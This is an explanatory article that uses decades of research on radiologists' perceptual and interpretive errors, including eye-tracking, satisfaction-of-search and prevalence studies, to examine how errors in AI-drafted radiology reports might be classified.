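# Classifying the errors of generative AI with the help of research on radiologists' errors

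## What is being compared when AI errors are set beside radiologists' errors?

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and report their findings in writing. Researchers have counted and classified their mistakes since the 1940s. Generative AI systems now draft reports from the same images, and their drafts contain errors familiar to radiologists. A draft may describe a disease the patient does not have, omit a tumor, or place fluid beside the right lung when it is beside the left. Because the errors are similar, the research on radiologists could help classify those of AI, perhaps even outside medicine. How useful the comparison is depends on what radiologists and AI systems each do when they read an image, and on who decides that either has made an error.

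### How a radiologist and a model each produce a report

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides the radiologist's work into four steps. Detection means noticing something that deserves a closer look, recognition means deciding that it is abnormal, discrimination means identifying the type of abnormality, and diagnosis means naming the disease. The later steps all depend on detection.

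An older model by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, summarized in *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*, describes how the reader gets to a given spot in the image. The reader first glances at the whole image and forms a global impression, already influenced by expectations, then inspects particular parts and finally decides what they mean. Brady (2016) insists in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that the resulting report is an opinion, which the radiologist forms by weighing the image together with the patient's circumstances, history and earlier scans. A finding is an observation that the report states or should state.

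A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, drafts a report differently than a radiologist does. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. An image encoder turns the X-ray into numerical features, and a connecting layer converts those features into "visual tokens", which have the same format as the word fragments a language model processes. The language model receives these tokens with a written instruction and predicts the report one fragment at a time, basing each prediction on the image and the words already produced. Developers train such systems on large collections of images and radiologists' reports on them. One collection, MIMIC-CXR, holds about 377,000 chest X-rays.

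This design has no obvious counterpart to the moment when a radiologist notices a spot and decides to mention it. Something like detection and decision may happen inside the network, but the draft does not show them, and Mehmood and colleagues note that most systems cannot reliably tie a statement to a region of the image. At the outset, then, we can compare only finished reports, and we need separate evidence to establish that similar errors arise in similar ways.

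### One X-ray and three errors

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and a nodule in the right upper lung (a small rounded spot that could be an early cancer). A vision-language model (VLM) drafts a report that describes a right pleural effusion and an enlarged heart but does not mention the nodule.

The enlarged heart is an error of commission, a statement that the input does not support. Radiologists call this over-reading or a false positive. The missing nodule is an error of omission, because the image shows it and the report should have included it. Radiologists call this under-reading or a miss, and Waite and colleagues reserve "miss" for lesions that a reader could have perceived, not fundamentally ambiguous ones. A nodule too faint for anyone to make out reflects a limit of the X-ray, not an error by the reader.

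The effusion example is an error of localization, in which a real finding is assigned to the wrong side, organ, region or image area. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of AI models on radiological images, has a matching category, "mislocalization", for an abnormality that is correctly identified but put in the wrong place. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar term "location-related error" differently, for what would be an omission in the terms above. The radiologist misses an abnormality because it lies outside the area they are deliberately examining, often at the edge of the image.

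Localization is also the least stable of the three categories, because scorers can count the misplaced effusion as no error, one error or two. If they check only whether the patient has an effusion somewhere, the draft is correct. *The FROC paradigm*, a book chapter on measuring how well readers find abnormalities, describes a reader who gets credit this way as "right for the wrong reason". In the chapter's free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) method, readers mark each suspicious place. A mark far from any real abnormality counts as false, and the real abnormality still counts as missed, so the misplaced effusion counts as two errors.

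*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring AI-written chest X-ray reports against a human reference report, counts the wrong-side effusion as one error. It matches the effusion in the draft to the one in the reference report, then deducts for the wrong side. Scores range from just above −1 to 1, and a blank "normal" report scores 0 when the patient has abnormalities. If the effusion, the nodule and the enlarged heart each carry a weight of 0.5, the value for findings that call for action but are not urgent, the 0.5 penalty for the wrong side reduces the effusion's credit to 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 for the invented heart finding leaves −0.25, which the formula for negative scores converts to −0.25/1.25 = −0.2. Counting the effusion as one omission plus one commission would leave −1 and give a score of −0.5.

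Baharoon and colleagues argue that an imprecise finding deserves partial credit because it still directs the radiologist's attention to the relevant abnormality. This is persuasive when the draft places a nodule slightly too high in the correct lung, but less persuasive when it places an effusion on the wrong side, since it then directs attention to the healthy half of the chest.

"Hallucination", the usual word for such AI errors, does not distinguish between them unless the writer defines it. In the narrow sense it means fluent output that the input does not support, which covers reporting an enlarged heart that the image does not show but not missing a nodule. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) adopts a definition of this kind, yet its examples include missed findings and incorrect laterality (the wrong side of the body). A hallucination rate that counts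 missed findings measures something different from one that follows the narrow definition.

### Accuracy, grounding and honesty

The statement about the heart is accurate if it is true of the patient, and grounded if the input given to the model supports it. A statement can have either property without the other. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point formally. For example, the model might write "enlarged heart" because many similar reports contain the phrase. If an ultrasound later confirmed it, the statement would be accurate but ungrounded. If a technician put the left-right marker on the wrong side of the film, a faithful description of that film would be grounded but false.

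*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, similarly distinguishes hallucination, which is inconsistency with a source, from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge. It counts training data as a source alongside the user's input. This definition of a source is too broad for radiology drafts, because a sentence can agree with thousands of training reports without being supported by the patient's X-ray.

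A system is honest if what it states, including its stated confidence, agrees with what it internally represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and uses "accuracy" for whether the belief matches the facts. A model that represents the effusion as right-sided and writes "right" is mistaken but honest. Omissions fit badly into this scheme. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that believes everything it states, so leaving the nodule out of a draft cannot be dishonest by that definition, whatever the model represents internally.

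### Error, discrepancy and the standard of truth

Calling something an error presumes a right answer that the reader should have reached. Brady points out that radiologists often have no such answer, and he prefers "discrepancy" for a reasonable difference of opinion between conscientious practitioners. Onder and colleagues describe a case of each. In the case of error, a 48-year-old man fell two meters, and the radiologist on call reported one displaced fracture in a neck vertebra but missed another in the same bone. In the case of discrepancy, a 13-year-old boy who fed pigeons came in short of breath, with hazy nodules throughout his lungs. One radiologist favored an allergic lung disease because of the pigeons and the boy's blood tests, while another thought a disease of the lung's veins more likely because of thickened tissue and an enlarged artery. Each had good arguments and knew the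 other's view, and the report mentioned both possibilities.

Tissue from surgery or autopsy sometimes shows whether a radiologist's reading was wrong. But Brady notes that a reading is usually judged to be an error because it departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers, and Waite and colleagues say the same.

Peers are an imperfect standard, partly because of hindsight. In a 1993 study that Brady cites, reviewers reexamined earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They identified signs of the cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know the later findings and in 75% when they did, so hindsight nearly doubled the number of apparent omissions. Radiologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In a 2010 study, also in Brady's review, three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans without knowing the original reports.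 They differed in a major way from a colleague's earlier reading in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%.

One response is to measure reviewers' disagreement and report it. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* describes a procedure in which three reviewers assess a small sample of studies, and the spread of their opinions determines a confidence interval around the error rate. The interval is wide when reviewers often disagree, which shows readers how uncertain the rate is.

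Evaluations of AI reports commonly add another layer of opinion. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes how six radiologists marked errors in 200 candidate reports, which a program had picked from other patients' records. They compared each one with the patient's reference report, not with the X-ray. The method is practical, but it treats one radiologist's opinion as the truth. Suppose the radiologist who wrote the reference report had also missed the nodule in the right upper lung. A draft that left it out would then score as correct, and a draft that included it would be marked as containing a false finding. Some errors that researchers record as AI commissions may therefore be human omissions, or discrepancies like the one between the two radiologists over the boy with the pigeons.

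### Sensitivity, false positives and the decision threshold

Researchers can count errors once they have a standard of truth, even an imperfect one. Sensitivity is the share of real abnormalities that a reader reports, so omissions lower it. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases in which the reader reports an abnormality, so commissions raise it. Both depend on the decision threshold, the amount of evidence that a reader or model requires before reporting a finding. A reader who mentions every faint shadow will catch more nodules but also report more that aren't there. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the standard way to show this trade-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for the same group of patients at every possible threshold.

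A reporting threshold can explain only some omissions. *The FROC paradigm* describes a schematic mammogram with two real lesions, on which a radiologist finds three regions suspicious. The first is beside a real lesion and gets the top rating of 4. The second is normal tissue and gets a 1. The third is also normal tissue, but it falls below the radiologist's reporting threshold and stays unmarked. Raising the threshold just above 1 would remove the false mark without losing the one beside the real lesion, while lowering it would add a second false mark. No threshold would lead the radiologist to mark the other real lesion, which the radiologist never noticed. The VLM may have left the nodule out of its draft because the nodule fell below a threshold or because the VLM never detected it, and the draft alone is not enough to tell which.

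Free-text reports also make errors harder to count. A false-positive rate requires a fixed number of chances to be wrong, but the writer of a report can always add another false finding. The FROC method therefore divides the number of false marks by the number of images. The result can exceed one, as in the chapter's example of 35 false marks on 21 cases.

### What would make a taxonomy principled

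The categories of a principled taxonomy should cover the errors without overlapping. The misplaced effusion shows how hard that is, and so does *RadCoT*, a method for finding errors in radiology reports. Three radiologists assigned each error to one of five categories described as mutually exclusive. One category combines omissions with insertions. Another, for mismatches between a report's findings and its conclusion, includes key findings that the conclusion leaves out, so a dropped finding could go in either category.

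Raters working separately should also agree on which category an error belongs to. Brady reports that in 2014 the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain judged a related task, grading errors, to be unreliable, with poor agreement. Naming the type of an error may be easier than grading it, but this still needs to be shown.

In practice, it matters most that the categories point to causes, and so to remedies. A checklist for searching the image might help a radiologist who missed a nodule because they never looked at the right upper lung, but it wouldn't help one who looked straight at the nodule and took it for a blood vessel, although both would write the same report. Some taxonomies of AI errors start from the cause. Alshahrani and Behzad describe one, by Brooks and Anastasio, that separates hallucinations due to faulty training data from those due to the model itself, so that developers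 know which to repair.

Finally, the categories should apply across tasks. Baharoon and colleagues built their severity rules for chest X-rays and expect to have to adapt them for other kinds of imaging, and Alshahrani and Behzad find that nobody has validated the existing taxonomies across the main types of scan. Text without images is a harder test. A model that summarizes a patient's written record can invent a drug allergy or leave one out, much as the draft did with the heart and the nodule, but it is less clear what the equivalent of putting a real finding in the wrong place would be.

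## How do radiologists classify their own errors?

The earliest classification of radiologists' errors came out of tuberculosis screening and had two categories, under-reading (omissions) and over-reading (commissions). *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes how American researchers in the 1940s counted both kinds of error to learn which type of chest X-ray worked best for screening large numbers of people. Their results, published in 1947, did not show that any type of X-ray worked best, but the profession was alarmed by how often the five readers disagreed with one another and with themselves.

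L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in San Francisco, confirmed the problem in 1949. Together the two reports showed that readers disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. Garland warned that patients were getting "false security on the one hand and needless alarm on the other". Later researchers kept the distinction between under-reading and over-reading and tried to add the reasons for each error.

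### How often radiologists err

Two error rates recur in this literature. Brady, citing the radiologist Leonard Berlin, gives 3–5% for everyday readings and about 30% for readings that researchers check in retrospect. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* that researchers get the lower rate when they divide errors by all examinations, including normal ones, and the higher rate when they divide by abnormal examinations only.

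Garland illustrated the difference with an example of 100 X-rays, 10 of which show disease. A reader misses disease in three of the 10 and wrongly reports it in two of the other 90. The reader's error rate is 5% across all the X-rays, but the reader missed 30% of the patients with disease.

Garland found that experienced radiologists missed disease in about 30% of chest X-rays that showed signs of it (omissions) and reported disease in about 2% of those that didn't (commissions). How errors divide between the two types also depends on how many of the patients are ill. If 10 patients in 100 are ill, these rates produce three omissions and about two commissions. If only one in 100 is ill, as might happen in screening, the same rates produce between six and seven commissions for every omission.

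Waite and colleagues report that error rates in academic hospitals range from 13% to 90%, depending on the experimental conditions and on what counts as an error.

### Twelve types of error

In *Error in radiology* (1992), Renfrew and colleagues reviewed 182 cases from problem case conferences, meetings where a department discusses what went wrong. They classified the cases with a system then 20 years old and a newer one, and found that the sources of error had changed very little. Of the 182 errors, 56 were mishaps (38 complications and 18 failures of communication). The other 126 were errors in reading the images (64 false negatives, 15 false positives and 47 misclassifications). The team also listed causes, such as failing to consult old scans, working from an incomplete clinical history, or ending the search after finding one abnormality.

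In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) revised this work into the classification that radiologists now use most. They collected 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, meaning that radiologists had missed something that a later examination revealed. In 196 of these cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a subsequent examination, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*. Two radiologists sorted the 1,269 errors into twelve types.

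The table below shows how common each type of error was. The shares of errors come from Brady and from *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024). The shares of examinations come from *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024), and the share of errors that were complications is calculated from them.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of 1,269 errors | Share of 656 examinations |
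|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist missed a visible finding | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw an abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause | 9% | 17% |
| Location | The radiologist missed a finding outside the area under scrutiny | 7% | 14% |
| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too much on an earlier report | 6% | 12% |
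| Prior examination | The radiologist did not consult earlier scans or reports | 5% | 11% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist saw a finding but did not know enough to interpret it | 3% | 6% |
| Technique | The limits of the examination hid the finding | 2% | 4% |
| History | The radiologist had a wrong or incomplete clinical history | 2% | 3% |
| Over-reading (also "complacency") | The radiologist gave a finding more importance than it deserved | 1% | 2% |
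| Complication | A procedure harmed the patient | about 0.5% | 1% |
| Poor communication | A correct report did not reach the clinician | 0.08% | about 0% |

Sorantin and colleagues list under-reading at 82% in a column labelled only "frequency", while the usual figure is 42%. Both percentages come from the same count of about 538, which is 82% of the 656 examinations and 42% of the 1,269 errors. The percentages for the other error types convert in the same way. The shares of examinations add up to 196% because, as Sorantin and colleagues note, some errors occurred in combination.

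"Location" in the table refers to Onder and colleagues' location-related error, in which a radiologist misses a finding rather than reporting it in the wrong place. None of the twelve types covers errors of localization, and reviewers treat these errors inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues exclude left-right reversals from their review as careless slips of terminology, although they warn that the consequences can be severe. Yet they attribute a beginner's error to lack of knowledge when the beginner assigns a lesion in the brain's frontal lobe to the parietal lobe. Onder and colleagues count typing errors in a report as failures of communication.

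These data therefore give no rate for localization errors. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015) suggests that radiologists disagree about where findings are. In blind double readings of 119 randomly selected scans by eight neuroradiologists, the two readings differed on the location or severity of findings in 9.2% of cases, but this figure does not separate location from severity.

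### Perceptual and interpretive errors

Radiologists often reduce longer lists of errors to two broad kinds. A perceptual error is a failure to notice a visible abnormality. In an interpretive error, also called a cognitive error, the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and interpretive errors at 20–40%.

Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose radiologists made both kinds of error. The 56-year-old man had received radiotherapy for throat cancer, and four MRI scans at different times showed an abnormal signal in his right jaw. The first two reports did not mention it. On the third scan, the radiologist noticed the signal but took it for a metastasis, a tumor that had spread from elsewhere. The patient actually had bone damage from the radiotherapy, together with an infection.

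Onder and colleagues also divide the twelve types into perceptual and interpretive errors. They treat under-reading, satisfaction of search and location as perceptual, and these make up 71% of the errors that Kim and Mansfield counted. Over-reading, faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge are interpretive and make up 13%. Prior examination, history and satisfaction of report can be either, depending on the case, and make up another 13%. The few remaining errors arose before or after the reading.

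Researchers have not always meant the same thing by "perceptual", so these percentages are not all comparable. Renfrew and colleagues used the word for all 126 reading errors, including false positives and misclassifications. Under the narrower definition, only the 64 false negatives would count as perceptual. They make up 51% of the reading errors, which is below the usual range.

Even the narrower definition requires reviewers to know whether the radiologist noticed the abnormality, and they seldom do. A radiologist who mistakes a nodule for a blood vessel writes the same report as one who never noticed it, so a reviewer who calls every omission perceptual is partly guessing. Researchers need other evidence, such as records of eye movements, to tell the two errors apart.

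### Sorting errors by stage

Iannessi and colleagues object that the twelve types do not follow the order in which causes operate and are therefore hard for hospitals to use in managing risk. Their DAC framework instead assigns each error to the data, analysis or communication stage. Data errors arise while the radiologist gathers images and background information. Analysis errors are failures to detect a finding or to characterize it correctly. Communication errors arise when the result goes to the physician or patient.

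One of their examples of a data error involves a 53-year-old melanoma patient whose surgeons had gone through the breastbone to stabilize a vertebra. The radiologist did not know about the operation and mistook its effect on the breastbone for a metastasis. This was an error of commission, but looking at the scan more carefully would probably not have prevented it, because the radiologist needed the surgical history.

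Iannessi and colleagues explain the role of such information with Bayes' rule, p(H|D) ∝ p(D|H) × p(H). The probability of a hypothesis H, such as metastasis, once the radiologist has seen the image data D, p(H|D), is proportional to the probability of such an image if the hypothesis were true, p(D|H), multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the image, p(H). A defect in the breastbone could fit either a metastasis or past surgery, so the radiologist could not tell which it was from the image alone. The melanoma made metastasis more probable beforehand, and the missing history made surgery seem less probable than it was.

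When Iannessi and colleagues regroup the twelve types in this way, 16% of errors are data errors, 70% are failures of detection, 13% are failures of characterization, and almost none are failures of communication. The framework makes the likely remedy easier to see, but its boundaries are disputable. It classes location errors as data errors, whereas Onder and colleagues call them perceptual. The perceptual label seems better, because a radiologist can make a location error even when the data are complete. Brady gives an example in which a radiologist missed a metastasis on the top slice of an MRI scan.

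### How the choice of cases hides false alarms

The shares in the table describe delayed diagnoses, so they are a poor guide to how often radiologists make each type of error in practice. If a radiologist misses a tumor, a later scan may reveal it, and the earlier reading then counts as a delayed diagnosis. If a radiologist reports a nodule that isn't there, the error enters the sample only if it distracts from the true diagnosis and so delays it. The 1% share for over-reading is therefore partly a result of how Kim and Mansfield chose their cases.

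Renfrew and colleagues included errors other than delayed diagnoses, and false positives made up 12% of the reading errors in their sample. The sample was also selective, because it contained only cases that someone had noticed and considered worth presenting to colleagues.

False alarms are a central concern in breast cancer screening. Brady cites a false-positive rate of up to 61% for screening mammography. He doesn't say what this is a percentage of, but it is probably a woman's chance of at least one false alarm over many years of screening, not the rate for a single mammogram. Even so, women in the United States had more than 38 million screening mammograms in 2013, and a classification based on those readings would have been very unlikely to put over-reading near the bottom.

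Much of the older research has the same bias toward misses. In a 1981 study that Brady summarizes, researchers reviewed earlier chest X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. They found a false-negative rate of 40%, with lesions that were visible but unreported. Because every patient in such a study has cancer, it cannot measure how often radiologists suspect cancer in people who don't have it.

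Blind rereading of randomly selected scans avoids this problem, because nobody has to discover an error before a scan enters the sample. In the head CT study, the paired readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases. Peer-review programs, in which radiologists check one another's work, report lower discrepancy rates. A contradiction can reveal an error of commission as easily as one of omission, although it does not show which reader was wrong.

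### Outcomes, causes and agreement between raters

The twelve types also mix descriptions of what is wrong with a report, such as "under-reading" and "over-reading", with explanations of why it went wrong, such as "satisfaction of search" and "lack of knowledge", so one error can belong to several types. Zhang and colleagues present a 60-year-old woman with two separate lung cancers. The radiologists found a nodule at the top of her right lung, stopped searching and missed one in the left, just above the aortic arch, where radiologists commonly miss abnormalities. This error is under-reading, and its cause fits both "satisfaction of search" and "location".

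Such overlap seems to have been common. In the published figures, under-reading applied to 82% of examinations and satisfaction of search to 44%. These add up to 126%, so at least 26% of examinations must have received both labels, unless some received the same label twice.

Even when under-reading is the only label that applies to an error, it explains little about why the radiologist made it. Onder and colleagues describe a radiologist who missed a hip fracture and, when asked why, said he had expected fractures to appear as dark lines. This one was bright because the broken ends of the bone had been driven into each other. In another case, a patient with stomach cancer had thickened tissue in the abdomen. The radiologist immediately concluded that the cancer had spread, paid too little attention to the rest of the scan and overlooked a displaced feeding tube. Both errors count as under-reading,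 but teaching radiologists that fracture lines can be bright would help prevent only the first.

The types that could include commissions are no clearer. Onder and colleagues define over-reading as giving a finding too much clinical weight. In *Errors in Radiology*, Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024) call the same type complacency and describe it as attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which is also how they describe faulty reasoning. Some false positives may therefore be among the 9% of errors labeled faulty reasoning. But even if every case of over-reading, faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge were a commission, commissions would make up only 13% of errors. These definitions also assume that the radiologist saw something and misjudged it, so they don't clearly cover reports of findings that aren't in the image at all, which matters for classifying AI errors.

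Because the definitions overlap, it is important to know whether raters would choose the same type independently. The two radiologists classified the 656 examinations by consensus, which does not measure how often they would have agreed on their own.

Two 2026 studies measured agreement on a related task, finding errors in the text of radiology reports. Both used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists' agreement on whether a report contained an error was 0.78 at one center and 0.85 at another. For reports with confirmed errors, their agreement on individual categories ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Agreement was much lower in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which compared pairs of radiologists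 from a group of twelve, from residents to senior staff. Their agreement on detecting errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

Raters can therefore agree closely when they classify what is wrong with a text, but they may not. Neither study tested the harder judgment of why an error happened, which many of the twelve types require. For example, to choose between satisfaction of search and location, a rater has to decide whether a colleague stopped looking too soon or never looked at the edge of the scan, and the radiology report seldom shows which.

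## Why do trained readers miss abnormalities that are visible?

Eye tracking can show whether a radiologist looked at an abnormality that the report leaves out. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and used the recordings to sort the misses into search, recognition and decision errors. Researchers still use this scheme, although they now doubt part of it.

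### Search, recognition and decision errors

A reader's eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next. The reader sees fine detail only near each fixation, so researchers have to choose how close to a nodule counts as looking at it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the rules for the original experiment. If the reader's gaze never came to rest within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about three centimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away), the miss was a search error. If it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, the miss was a recognition error, because the reader had not picked the nodule out from the tissue around it. If it stayed longer, the miss was a decision error, because the reader had presumably noticed something there and wrongly dismissed it.

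About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the clinicians had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they failed to report. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) lists only two readers for this experiment, but several later studies found similar proportions (Wu and Wolfe, 2019, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*).

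Search and recognition errors are perceptual, while decision errors are interpretive. Perceptual errors therefore account for 55% of the misses in the 1978 figures, a little below Brady's range of 60–80% for errors in general. A reviewer who had only the reports and called every miss perceptual would have been wrong about 45% of them.

Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found no search errors when they tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they reported. In 65% of the misses, they looked for more than a second. The team also calculated how conspicuous each nodule in a larger set was from its size, contrast and sharpness, and found no significant difference between detected and missed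 nodules. The radiologists seem to have mistaken nodules for normal anatomy. Sharper images might not prevent this, since they would sharpen the normal anatomy too. However, these radiologists knew they were looking only for nodules, which may have made their search more thorough than it would be in a hospital.

### Scans with many slices

The mix of errors can differ between a chest X-ray, which is a single image, and a chest CT scan, which can contain 1,000 slices. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, report that decision errors, the largest group on chest X-rays, made up a relatively small share of the misses in one study of chest CT. In a study of three-dimensional images of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The mix can also differ between two kinds of abnormality in the same type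 of scan. On breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices, most missed masses were recognition errors, while missed tiny calcium deposits were evenly split between search and recognition errors.

One likely reason for the smaller share of decision errors is that CT separates structures that overlap on an X-ray, which makes it easier to tell a nodule from a rib or a blood vessel. But CT also gives radiologists far more to search. In an experiment summarized by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT searched only 26.7% of the lung on average, in a little over three minutes. Depending on the radiologist, the searched area contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. Nearly all correct detections (990 of 992) were within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. But radiologists also missed many nodules inside the area they searched, where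 detection rates ranged from 47% (47 of 100) to 83% (103 of 124).

How radiologists move through the slices may also affect what they miss. In a study of 24 radiologists, Drew and colleagues distinguished "scanners", who look widely across each slice while moving slowly through the stack, from "drillers", who keep their eyes on one region while scrolling quickly. Van De Luecht and Reed give search error rates of 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. But the drillers also read about 45 chest CT scans a week, compared with 20 for the scanners, so practice could explain the difference. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* also links drilling to better performance, but its data are correlational.

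Williams and Drew point out that a "search error" on CT can mean either that the radiologist never scrolled to the slice with the nodule or that the slice was on the screen but the radiologist looked elsewhere.

### The problem with a single cut-off

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is the weakest part of the scheme because it depends on a single viewing-time cut-off, and researchers disagree on what that should be. Williams and Drew describe the scheme with a cut-off of one second instead of 600 milliseconds. If a reader looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and does not report it, the miss is a decision error under the shorter cut-off and a recognition error under the longer one.

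Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that any single cut-off for looking time may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. Readers also differ in how long they need. In a study of chest X-rays that Williams and Drew cite, experts spent less time looking at nodules than trainees did. More of the experts' misses therefore counted as recognition errors, though they may have made the same wrong decisions as the trainees in less time.

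Berbaum and colleagues tried to avoid a time cut-off by having radiologists describe their search aloud as they read chest X-rays. Fewer misses counted as decision errors than under the time rule, which suggests that some long looks involve no conscious decision. But the radiologists also missed fewer abnormalities when they talked, so the method changed the behavior it was meant to measure.

Cain, Adamo and Mitroff instead derived the cut-off from thousands of trials in which people without medical training searched for the letter T among Ls. Their cut-off was about a quarter as long as the usual one, and they found little evidence of a sharp boundary. Their data better fitted models in which evidence accumulates while the eyes rest on an item, until it reaches a decision threshold. If those models are right, recognition and decision errors lie on a continuum, and in both the reader looked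 at the nodule but never gathered enough evidence to report it.

The boundary between search errors and other errors is firmer, but it also depends on an assumption about how far from the point of fixation a reader can detect a nodule. When Carmody and colleagues showed chest X-rays for only 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, detection rates fell by half for nodules five degrees away. Readers can therefore detect some nodules without looking directly at them.

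### Satisfaction of search

The term "satisfaction of search" comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop looking before they find another.

Berbaum and colleagues tested this theory about 30 years later. They prepared pairs of identical chest X-rays showing a real abnormality and added a simulated nodule to one X-ray in each pair, so that any difference in how well radiologists detected the real abnormality would be due to the nodule. Radiologists detected the real abnormality less well when the nodule was present, but they spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one. In a later experiment by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists spent less time on the X-rays with several abnormalities. However, they had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, which makes the result hard to interpret.

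Eye movements also count against the theory. According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists in Samuel's experiment had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Wu and Wolfe cite a study of chest X-rays in which 35% of satisfaction-of-search misses were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors and very few were search errors. For some abdominal examinations, though, search errors were the main type. Many researchers now prefer the term "subsequent search misses" because it does not imply a cause.

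One alternative explanation is that the first abnormality occupies attention or memory that the reader needs to find the second. When Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the screen as soon as the observer found it, observers missed fewer second targets. Another explanation is that finding one target prepares people to see similar ones. In a simulated search of airport baggage, observers missed the second item less often when it resembled the first.

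A reader's decision threshold can change too. In recent studies of digital chest X-rays, readers who had an extra nodule to find reported fewer of the other abnormalities but also made fewer false reports. Brunyé and colleagues describe this as a change in willingness to report, not an early end to the search. In older studies with X-ray film, detection fell but false reports did not, and nobody knows why the pattern changed.

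It is easy to overestimate the size of the effect. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining one is harder than average, and comparing it with targets that appear alone is unfair. Becker and colleagues therefore calculated how often observers should find a target A after finding a target B if the two discoveries are independent. Let P(A) be the share of two-target images in which the observer finds A. Among the images in which the observer finds both targets, let q be the share in which B comes first. Their formula for the expected rate then simplifies to

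P(A) × q / (P(A) × q + 1 − P(A)).

If P(A) is 0.8 and q is 0.7, the expected rate is 0.56/0.76, or about 74%. An observer who finds A in 80% of images would find it in only 74% of those where they found B first, even if finding B had no influence. Only a rate below 74% would be evidence of satisfaction of search. When Becker and colleagues applied this correction to data from a letter-search task, the effect remained significant, but its size (Cohen's d) was 0.95, compared with 1.63 under an earlier method.

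Satisfaction of search is therefore a difference between detection rates, which researchers measure over many images. A reviewer who learns that a radiologist reported one nodule and missed another cannot tell whether the radiologist would have missed the second without the first. Kim and Mansfield attributed 22% of errors to satisfaction of search, but that figure measures how often a miss accompanied another finding, not how often the other finding caused it.

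### The prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Brunyé and colleagues cite, untrained observers detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 70% when 1% did. Cancer is similarly rare in screening mammography, where about 0.3% of the women have it.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this affects experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

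The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers that had gone unreported in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were visible. False positives were less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

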